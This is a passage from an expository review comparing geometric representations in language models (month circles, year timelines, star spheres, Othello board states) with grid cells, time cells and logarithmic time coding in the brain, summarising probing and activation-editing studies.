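Each of these waves comes as a cosine and a sine of equal size, so the first two principal components are the cosine and sine of the once-a-year wave. Up to a constant factor, a month at position $x$ has the coordinates $(a_1\cos\pi x,\ a_1\sin\pi x)$. Since $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$, the months lie on a circle, with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart. These two components account for 61% of the variance of the month vectors in this example, and the next two account for 17%. The second pair completes two cycles a year, so it gives January and July the same coordinates. Plotting one of that pair as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringle crisp.

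A timeline of years has ends, so its waves don't need to join up. With $\sigma = 1$, the first two have $k$ of about 2.03 and 3.29. The first component rises through most of the period, while the second peaks in the middle and is low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an open arch, and the shorter waves add ripples to it. The Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves closely, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the word statistics for those years don't follow the same pattern as for other years.

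Places have two coordinates, so the waves run across a surface and the embeddings form a curved sheet. The 48 contiguous US states are also unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically for a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country and resemble those of static embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. This evidence is weaker than that for months and years, because they chose their model's parameters and compared the patterns by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it distinguished states whose names have two tokens.

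### Rebuilding a coordinate from waves

A probe for latitude or date has to produce a straight line, and waves are not straight. But a weighted sum of waves can come close to one. Between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\Big),$$

and a linear probe computes exactly this kind of weighted sum. With the first wave alone, the squared error is 39% of the variation in $x$. It falls to 24% with two waves, 17% with three and 6% with ten. Karkada and colleagues prove a general bound on the squared error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map, where $r$ is the number of principal components. Halving the bound for a map therefore takes about four times as many components.

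This bound assumes that the coordinate wraps round. A timeline with ends is easier to decode. With $\sigma = 1$, its first component accounts for 95% of the variation in date, so a high $R^2$ for dates requires only that nearby years have similar activation vectors. The probes on Llama-2 did better between countries than within them, which makes sense because the long waves have the largest amplitudes. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so a probe relies less on the short, faint waves that carry the detail.

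### A circle without the months' own counts

The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues set every month-month entry in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted entries.

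The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose the time of year $t$ is a hidden variable that raises or lowers the probability of each word, with word $i$ most likely around its own date $t_i$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)].$$

Averaged over the year, the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together is $P(i)P(j)[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$, where $K$ depends only on the gap between their dates, $t_i$ and $t_j$. All the seasonal words therefore share the same waves, whose eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. The months account for only 144 entries, too few to disturb the waves much. Compression matters because, in the idealised theory, an embedding with one dimension per word would reproduce the zeros in those entries.

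A further experiment supports this account. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. These embeddings place January next to February without any record of the two words together, which arguably satisfies the inference test for a cognitive map. But the embeddings come from factorising a table of counts, so a system can pass that test, at least in this weak form, without reasoning about the calendar.

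### From static embeddings to transformers

Gemma 2 2B's activations for months and years have much the same shapes as the static embeddings, but the theory doesn't explain how context changes them. In the static embeddings, May lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. Gemma's activations show the same distortion at every layer if the prompt is just the name of the month. If the name follows the words "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. This agrees with Barenholtz's finding that Llama-2's layers add accuracy to what the word vectors already contain.

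Two findings give some reason to expect transformers to inherit pair statistics. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that a model's attention, averaged over a corpus, correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. An experiment testing whether pair statistics cause the representations in transformers is still missing. Karkada and colleagues deleted the month pairs only for static embeddings, and did not train a language model on text without them.

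### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same amount is a symmetry, a rearrangement that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. Storan and colleagues prove that other symmetries also determine the geometry of embeddings, each with its own set of patterns in place of sines and cosines. They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up or down by the same interval leaves the table roughly unchanged, as does inverting the chords so that major and minor change places. A table with exactly these symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in the real one. The theory then predicts the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory, and the first two components of the chord embeddings matched this prediction almost perfectly.

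The same theory covers the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, prompted seven open models (32 to 235 billion parameters) with the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, using phrases such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from the top principal components of the activations to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time. In six of the models, the best $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.85, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predicted positions are accurate to roughly the right constellation or the one next to it.

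If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The three simplest are the $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates of a point on the sphere, which accounts for the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. The theory predicts that five more complicated patterns come next, followed by seven more, and Storan and colleagues found this order in the activations of five of the seven models.

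They also looked for the sphere in text. In four astronomy books totaling 131,000 words, the first three components of the co-occurrence matrix matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 in the language model Mistral Large 2. However, they had picked these four out of 24 books because co-occurrence in them already tracked the angles in the sky, so the result shows that stargazing guides can contain this geometry but is weaker evidence that language models learned it from them. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no such relation, because the names mostly have other meanings there.

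It is unclear what the sphere does for a language model. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that it was faint when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's age. The one model that did badly, gpt-oss-120b, could still give the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly. It probably does not use this sphere to answer that question.

### Grid cells as sums of waves

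Karkada and colleagues suggest that similar arguments may apply to grid cells. A triangular lattice is the sum of three waves,

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{k}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \cos(\mathbf{k}_2\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \cos(\mathbf{k}_3\cdot\mathbf{x}),$$

with equal wavelengths and directions 60 degrees apart. Each wave lays parallel stripes across the floor, and the cell fires where the crests of all three meet. If those points are 50 cm apart, the crests of each wave are 43 cm apart.

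Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, showed how such waves could arise in the brain. They simulated an animal wandering at random around a square box covered by the firing fields of 625 place cells, and computed the principal components of the cells' activity. The correlation between two place cells' activity depends only on the distance between their firing fields, so the components are waves for the same reason as with the months. These waves formed square patterns, and triangular lattices appeared only when the researchers allowed no negative connection weights and also gave the place-cell input an average of zero. The average score for how triangular a pattern is then rose from 0.30 to 1.07.

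The constraint against negative weights has a basis in anatomy, since most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory. It is less clear how the brain would make the input average zero. The model also produces only two lattice spacings, whereas rats have at least five. The ratio between the two is 1.4, close to the ratio measured in rats. The model does not use path integration, which Hafting and colleagues considered the probable source of the grid.

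Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, started from what an animal needs to predict. They used the successor representation, writing $M(s,s')$ for the discounted number of visits to place $s'$ that an animal now at $s$ can expect. (This $M$ is a different matrix from the one for words.) Multiplying the expected visits by the reward $R$ at each place gives the value of being at $s$:

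$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

If the food moves, the animal can work out new values at once without relearning $M$, although $M$ will gradually change as the animal's habits do. Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that when the animal is at $s$, the place cell for $s'$ fires in proportion to $M(s,s')$, so it signals expected visits to $s'$ and not just the animal's presence there. This explains why firing fields stretch backwards along a track that rats always run in one direction, and why they tend to stop at barriers. It also predicts larger fields near a reward, but recordings from a ring-shaped water maze did not show them.

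On this theory, grid cells are eigenvectors of $M$. Suppose an animal moves around a ring of twelve places, stepping left or right with equal probability. The eigenvectors are the same waves as for the months, and their eigenvalues are $1/(1-\gamma\cos(30^\circ n))$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later visits. If $\gamma = 2q/(1+q^2)$, or about 0.986, the successor representation, which contains the animal's expected discounted visits, equals the kernel matrix of the months' idealised co-occurrences from the worked example, up to a constant factor.

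Eigenvectors match grid cells less closely in two dimensions. In a rectangular room, the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the long and short walls, while real grid cells have about the same spacing in every direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues expect extra constraints, such as the ban on negative weights, to remove this difference. A bigger problem for the comparison with word embeddings is that grid cells reuse their layout across rooms. Cells with adjacent fields in one room keep them adjacent in the next, whereas the waves for the months come from the statistics of seasonal words and provide no layout for a new set of items. A static embedding also has nothing like the movement-based updating that maintains the grid pattern in the dark.

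Waves appear in the principal components of many kinds of smoothly varying data. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes periodic patterns in maps of genetic variation. These patterns arise simply because neighbouring populations have similar genes, and they can make past migrations harder to detect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a neural example, in which wave-like components arise just because neurons respond in the same way at slightly different times. Finding waves in both an embedding and the entorhinal cortex is therefore weak evidence that the two serve the same function.

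Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that the brain could use the waves (eigenvectors) in two ways, and they showed in simulations that both could work. Keeping only the long waves would smooth out noise in an animal's predictions. The places where the longest waves change sign, often doorways, would make good intermediate goals for planning a route. A language model would need the calendar waves for something else, such as working out which month comes five months after November.

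## Dates and durations in language models, time cells and the mental timeline

A date is a position in the calendar or in history, such as November or 1969, and a duration is a length of time, such as five months. Finding the month that comes five months after November combines the two. Elapsed time is how long ago something happened, and it grows as one waits. The probes for death years and headline dates showed that language models represent dates, and the models can also calculate with durations stated in text. The hippocampal formation tracks elapsed time while an animal or person lives through an interval.

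### Adding months to a date

A model could add five months by turning 150 degrees around the circle of months. Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, do something similar. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models use their circles too, giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 125 of the 144 month questions correctly and Llama 143, but on weekdays Mistral got only 31 of 49 and Llama 29. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, also has a circle of months but got only 10 of the month questions right, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

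Engels and colleagues then edited the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question starting from the new one. When they tried points inside and outside the weekday circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle is therefore enough for the model to identify the starting day. But the edit also removed any other information about the day, so it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

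Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They found no rotation around the circle of months. The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but probes at that token could not reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25.

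The best evidence comes from copying part of the layer-18 activation from one prompt to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt made the model output the month question's sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, an error they could not fully explain. It never made the model output a month. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. When the model got a question such as "twenty months after October" wrong, it had often computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

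The addition does use circles, but they belong to the decimal system. For a sum $n$, the activation contains approximations to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100.$$

For five months after November, $n = 11 + 5 = 16$. This falls six tenths of the way around the circle with period 10, which gives the last digit, 6, and at the starting point of the circle with period 2, which shows that the sum is even. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the small network at layer 18, perform most of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that network instead left accuracy at 86%.

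The two sets of results are compatible, because Engels and colleagues edited the model's representation at the word naming the starting month, while Feucht and colleagues studied where the model computes the answer. The calendar circle represents the month, and a general-purpose adder does the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, so other models, or questions about the month before, may work differently. They also didn't determine how the model converts a sum of 14 to February.

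Language models also need dates to select facts, such as who governed a country in a given year. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) traces the recall of such facts to particular attention heads (separate attention operations that run in parallel in each layer), which it calls temporal heads. Here the model uses the date as part of a query rather than as a position on a timeline.

### Cells that fire at a moment

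Researchers discovered time cells in experiments where rats had to wait. In an early experiment, rats ran in a wheel during the delay of a memory task, and hippocampal neurons fired in sequence, with a different group active at each moment. The sequences were similar when trials began the same way and different when they didn't, and they predicted which way the rat would go next, even when it was about to make a mistake.

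When a rat runs at a steady speed, the distance it covers increases in proportion to time, so time cells could be tracking distance instead. *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells* reanalysed a treadmill experiment that varied the speed to separate the two. Some cells tracked time and others tracked distance. Other researchers have found time cells in rats that were not moving.

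In 2011 MacDonald and colleagues reported time cells in rats that were waiting to respond to a smell. When the experimenters lengthened the wait, some cells stopped firing, some fired at a different moment and some that had been silent began to fire. *An event map of memory space in the hippocampus* calls this "retiming" and compares it to the remapping of place cells. Because of retiming, a given cell doesn't stand for "four seconds" in every situation, so time cells are a poor measure of elapsed time.

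Umbach, Kantak and colleagues (2020), in *Time cells in the human hippocampus and entorhinal cortex support episodic memory*, recorded from 27 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. The patients studied lists of 12 or 15 nouns for 30 to 40 seconds, did some arithmetic and then recalled the words in any order. Of 509 neurons, 79 fired at a consistent point in the study period and 60 at a consistent point during recall. Only 16 did both, and the times at which these 16 fired in the two periods were not correlated. Cells that kept their timing from list to list tended to come from sessions in which patients recalled neighbouring words together. This links time cells to memory for order only by correlation, and the time cells made no measurable difference to how many words patients recalled.

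### A logarithmic timeline

Time cells that fire later in an interval are fewer and fire for longer. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, tested whether this follows a logarithm. On a logarithmic timeline, the cells' peak times grow by a constant factor $b$, so that

$$t_n = t_0\, b^{\,n}, \qquad t_{n+1} - t_n = (b-1)\,t_n .$$

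If the first cell peaks at one second and $b = 2$, the next ones peak at 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The gaps between peaks grow in proportion to the time that has passed, so the firing fields must widen at the same rate to cover the interval evenly. The same number of cells peak between one and two seconds as between four and eight.

Averaging over trials can create this widening artificially. If a cell fires for one second on every trial but starts earlier on some trials than others, its average field will be wider than one second. Cao and colleagues found that this scatter between trials grew with a cell's peak time, so some of the widening in earlier studies was probably an artefact. They estimated the field separately for each trial, using 131 time cells from four rats during an eight-second run on a treadmill. The fields still widened in proportion to the delay, and the cells were spread evenly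 along a logarithmic axis.

The human data fit a logarithmic scale less well. Umbach and colleagues found the most time cells near the beginning and end of the interval, whereas a logarithmic scale starting at the beginning predicts the fewest at the end. The patients may have been anticipating the end, since the lists had a regular length. Cao (2024) reports that neurons represented both the time since past events and the time until future ones during an interval-reproduction task. A mixture of the two representations would put more cells at both ends.

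A logarithmic timeline is hard to keep up to date. If activity simply passed from cell to cell, it would have to move at a different speed in each part of the chain. Howard and Shankar proposed a way round this. In their account, an event excites a set of neurons that then decay, each at its own rate $s$. If $f(t)$ is the input at time $t$, each neuron's activity $F$ follows

$$\frac{dF(s,t)}{dt} = -s\,F(s,t) + f(t),$$

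so it depends only on the neuron's current activity and the current input. Together the neurons hold a record of the recent past that mathematicians call its Laplace transform.

Time cells come from comparing neurons whose activity decays at similar rates. In a simplified version, a time cell's activity is the difference between a neuron that decays at a rate of 0.5 per second and one that decays at a rate of 1. This difference, $e^{-0.5\tau} - e^{-\tau}$, starts at zero, peaks 1.4 seconds after the event and then fades. Halving both rates moves the peak to 2.8 seconds and makes the curve twice as wide. Rates that differ by a constant factor therefore produce the widening and thinning that Cao and colleagues measured.

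### The drifting signal in the entorhinal cortex

Some neurons in the lateral entorhinal cortex behave somewhat like this. In *Integrating time from experience in lateral entorhinal cortex*, Tsao, Sugar and colleagues (2018) recorded from rats for more than an hour while the animals foraged in a box whose walls were black on some trials and white on others. The firing rates of 20% of cells in this region depended on time alone, rising or falling at a range of speeds. The same was true of 4.5% of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, and 2% in the part of the hippocampus they recorded from.

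A linear decoder was 88% accurate at identifying which of the 24 trials and breaks a ten-second sample came from, compared with 4% for guessing. It was almost as accurate without the time-selective cells as with an equally large random sample of all cells, so the signal is spread across the population.

Tsao and colleagues then asked whether the signal comes from a clock or from the rat's changing experience. A clock should work equally well whatever the rat is doing. But when rats repeatedly ran the same figure-of-eight route, accuracy at identifying the trial fell to 11%, from 22% in matched foraging data (chance was 5%). Accuracy at identifying the moment within a trial rose to 45%, from 18%, close to chance. The signal seems to follow changes in the rat's experience, which occurred mainly over the whole session in the box and over each lap on the track.

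The time axes that Feuerstein and colleagues built from news articles are similar, since they seemed to follow changing topics. A decoder can order the parts of a record of almost anything that changes slowly, including news coverage or a rat's experience over an afternoon. Good decoding of time is therefore weak evidence of a representation whose function is to keep time.

### Seeing the years from the present

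Psychologists study people's memory for dates through the idea of a mental timeline. Gauthier and van Wassenhove asked people to imagine themselves at another date, such as nine years in the future, and to judge whether historical events came before or after it. People were faster and more accurate when an event was further from the imagined date, so they judge distance in time from a viewpoint that they can move. They were slower and less accurate overall when they had to move it away from the present.

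The hippocampus helps to encode the order of remembered events. In *Temporal Dissociation of Neocortical and Hippocampal Contributions to Mental Time Travel*, Schurr, Nitzan and colleagues (2018) asked whether it also encodes how those events relate in time to the person remembering them. This question differs from the one about time cells because it concerns intervals, such as nine years, that participants do not live through during the experiment.

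Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, argue that large language models have a viewpoint as well. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, and compared the ratings with three measures of distance. One is the difference between the logarithms of the two years. Another is the number of digits that must change to turn one year into the other. The third takes 2025 as the present and uses each year's distance from it:

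$$d(i,j) = \Big|\log|2025-i| \;\mp\; \log|2025-j|\Big|,$$

with a minus sign if both years are on the same side of 2025 and a plus sign if they are not. On this measure 2015 and 2020 are 0.69 apart, but 1525 and 1530 are only 0.01 apart. That kind of compression is known as the Weber-Fechner law, under which the perceived size of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its actual size. The table gives the share of variation ($R^2$) that each measure explains in the ratings of six of the models, and in the similarities between the year vectors of three embedding models.

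| Model | Log of the year | Digits changed | Log distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-embedding-8B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
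| Gemini-embedding-001 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Distance from 2025 fits best for six of the 12 models that gave ratings, and it beats the next-best measure by less than 0.1 each time. When Li and colleagues asked about "numbers" instead of "years", the plain logarithm usually fit best, so the word "year" changes how the models compare the same digits. There is also some support for a viewpoint even without choosing 2025 in advance. In the five models with a fairly clear result, neighbouring years were least alike between 2010 and 2024.

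The evidence for logarithmic compression is weaker. From 1525 to 2524 the logarithm of the year is almost a straight line, so a good fit to it is weak evidence of compression. The measure centred on 2025 is strongly curved, but it puts 2015 and 2035 further apart (4.6) than 1525 and 2015 (3.9), because 2015 and 2035 are on opposite sides of the present. Some of its success may therefore come from models separating past years from future ones. Li and colleagues did not test a measure with a reference year but no logarithm, which would have shown how much the compression adds.

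They also found neurons that were least active for years near the present and more active for years further away. This pattern was clearest in the larger models. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 accounted for 76% of the variation in these neurons' activity for past years. Since that layer is the best of many, the figure probably overstates how well the logarithm describes the model as a whole.

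### Whether the shared logarithm means a shared mechanism

Compression is common in nervous systems. As Cao and colleagues point out, the visual system compresses space with distance from the centre of gaze, and neurons in the monkey parietal cortex respond to the logarithm of the number of items. These systems represent different things, and we can't identify the mechanism behind any of them from a curve they share.

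The embedding models show the same pattern as the language models without being prompted to rate anything, and Li and colleagues conclude that the pattern is partly present in the training text. This evidence is indirect, because embedding models are themselves trained networks. But a system trained on text would plausibly represent distant years as similar, because few documents describe distinct events in 2413, and fewer describe 1540 than 2010. In Howard and Shankar's account, by contrast, the compression of time cells comes from the spread of the neurons' decay rates, regardless of how much happens in the interval.

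The timeline of a time cell population restarts with each new interval, and people can shift their viewpoint to another date. Telling a language model that the current year is 1900 would help distinguish the two explanations of its reference year. If the reference year only reflects how much text there is about each period, the years around 2020 should remain the easiest to tell apart. If the model has a movable viewpoint, the years that are easiest to tell apart should shift towards 1900. Li and colleagues did not vary the date in this way.

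A standard language model has no direct access to elapsed time. Its position encoding counts tokens, so an hour's pause between two messages makes no difference unless the text includes a timestamp. The closest counterpart to a time cell would be a representation of position within a text, such as the count some models keep of characters since the last line break.

Judged by the four tests, months have a clear layout in language models. Experiments by Engels and colleagues and by Feucht and colleagues show that models use their representations of months, and this evidence is better than any available for places. The model also computes sums for questions it is unlikely to have seen, which is a modest case of inference. Reuse is the most surprising result, because the model uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. However, it reuses only the arithmetic, not the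 layout of the calendar.

Time cells also have a layout, since their order follows the order of moments. The recordings link them to choices and to the order of recall, but none of these studies disturbed the cells to see whether behaviour changed as the timeline predicts, and none tested inference. A longer delay reshuffles time cells, so in how they are reused they resemble place cells more than grid cells. The decay rates in Howard and Shankar's account could apply to any interval, as the grid lattice applies to any room, and the drifting cells of the lateral entorhinal cortex are a candidate source of those rates. But the drift changes with what the animal is doing, and a fixed scale would not be expected to.

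## Board positions in transformers trained on Othello moves

Word statistics explain much of what probes find about places and dates. They explain less in a board game, where the effect of a move depends on the moves before and after it. Each sequence of moves also leads to exactly one position, which researchers can compute and compare with a network's activations. The most closely studied case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves.

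### Why the moves don't show the board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. With rows lettered and columns numbered, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose the first three moves are D6, C4 and B3.

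| After | B3 | C4 | D4 | D5 | D6 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | black | white | – | white | black |
| Black plays D6 | – | – | black | black | black | white | black |
| White plays C4 | – | white | white | black | black | white | black |
| Black plays B3 | black | black | white | black | black | white | black |

White placed the disc on C4, but it is now black because Black's move to B3 trapped it against the black disc on D5. If Black had played E3 instead, the disc on C4 would have stayed white. A record of who put down each disc would therefore give the wrong color for three of the seven discs. It can also be unclear whose turn it is, because a player with no legal move must pass and the list of moves doesn't mark passes.

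White can now play B4, C6, D7, E6 or F6. If C4 were white, B4 would trap nothing and become illegal, while A2 would become legal because it would trap B3. Predicting legal moves therefore requires information about the colours of the discs, which the list does not include.

### Probing and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers and one token for each of the 60 playable squares. Its input does not describe the board or specify which squares are adjacent. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

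The network can't have reached that score by memorising games, because Othello has far too many possible ones. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong when they trained it on the activations of an untrained Othello-GPT.

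Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing it. They adjusted the activation at the latest move, step by step, until the probe reported a different state for one chosen square. They repeated this in each of the later layers, which otherwise partly restored the original board. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missing. If an edit turned C4 white in the position above but didn't change the output, the network would make two errors, by including B4 and leaving out A2.

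Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so it must compute legal moves from something that behaves like a board. This is much better evidence that a network uses its representation than any edit has produced for Llama-2's representations of places.

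### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network Li and colleagues studied represents the board linearly when discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. Li and colleagues had concluded that the board representation was essentially nonlinear.

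The difference comes down to a product. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, let $r$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. Then

$$c = p\,r .$$

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of $p$ and $r$, but no weighted sum equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why it could recover the colours. The relative code also suits the task, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players once each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours".

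To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a single direction from the probe to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 with this edit, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. This method is much simpler than a step-by-step search through a nonlinear probe, which might find strange activations that happen to give the desired output. Adding one fixed direction makes that much less likely.

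Probe scores also need a baseline, because many discs never change colour. Garg's baseline predicted the board from information such as who placed each disc and how long ago, without simulating any flips. The results below all use linear decoders.

| Labels | Baseline without flips | Probe on Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 0.762 | 0.745 |
| Mine / theirs / empty | 0.803 | 0.986 |

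The linear black-and-white score is therefore not evidence of anything beyond the placement of discs, although it is far above the 0.46 from always guessing the most common state. Disc placement alone can't explain the mine-and-theirs score. Nonlinear probes for black and white also beat the baseline, but by less in Garg's tests (0.89 against 0.80) than in the original experiment, probably because Garg trained them on fewer positions.

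Researchers have since repeated the finding with seven language models trained on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama-2. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their board features were very similar.

### A bag of local rules

In 2024 a team that analysed Othello-GPT thought the network probably tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent local rules whose effects add up to the right board, rather than a single procedure for flipping discs. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct it when it is wrong.

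Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how many neurons such rules can describe. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the state of the board, using at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule describes one line of discs that makes one move legal.

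They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched a particular line. On the 48 squares outside the centre, when that line made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different line made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in most cases the network still gave the move a fair probability, so other neurons must perform much of the same computation.

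These findings concern how the network computes the board, and they don't weaken the evidence that it represents one. The edits by Nanda and colleagues work whether a single algorithm or many special cases produced the representation. Local rules may even be the only practical option, because a transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers and can't finish one board, feed it back in and apply the next move. But the rules do undermine any suggestion that the network has learned flipping as a general principle, since it has to learn the same pattern again for each part of the board.

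If Othello-GPT relies on a collection of fallible rules, it should sometimes make mistakes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The much lower error rate of 0.01% counts only its top prediction. They divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap nothing and those that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from each other.

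Cao and colleagues also tested a way to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. They measured the distance between the activations at successive moves, $d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|$, and compared it with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. The distances tended to shrink after an illegal move. A score based on this comparison ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 75% when they first processed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler features. The network's activity is therefore somewhat sensitive to broken rules, but Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations to see whether this sensitivity affects its predictions.

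### Boards or sets of legal moves

Different boards can have the same legal moves. In the position above, White would have the same five options if the disc on B3 were white. Distinguishing such boards would not immediately help a network trained only to predict the next move.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks do distinguish them when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. If $x$ and $x'$ are two sequences of moves, $\phi(x)$ is the board that $x$ leads to and $\hat m(x)$ is the network's prediction, the two scores are

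$$R = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$D = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ is high if the network treats different move sequences that lead to the same board alike. It would also be high if the network gave the same answer for every game, so $D$ is needed too. In Othello, the networks generalised mainly according to the set of legal next moves and only weakly according to the board. Networks with better scores also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them on new tasks that depend on the board.

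A linear probe recovers nearly the whole arrangement of the pieces from Othello-GPT. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* therefore overstates the case for this network when it says that the models do badly at inferring the overall arrangement. The test by Vafa and colleagues shows which information a network uses most readily when it learns a new task, and a network can contain information that it does not use after further training on a few examples.

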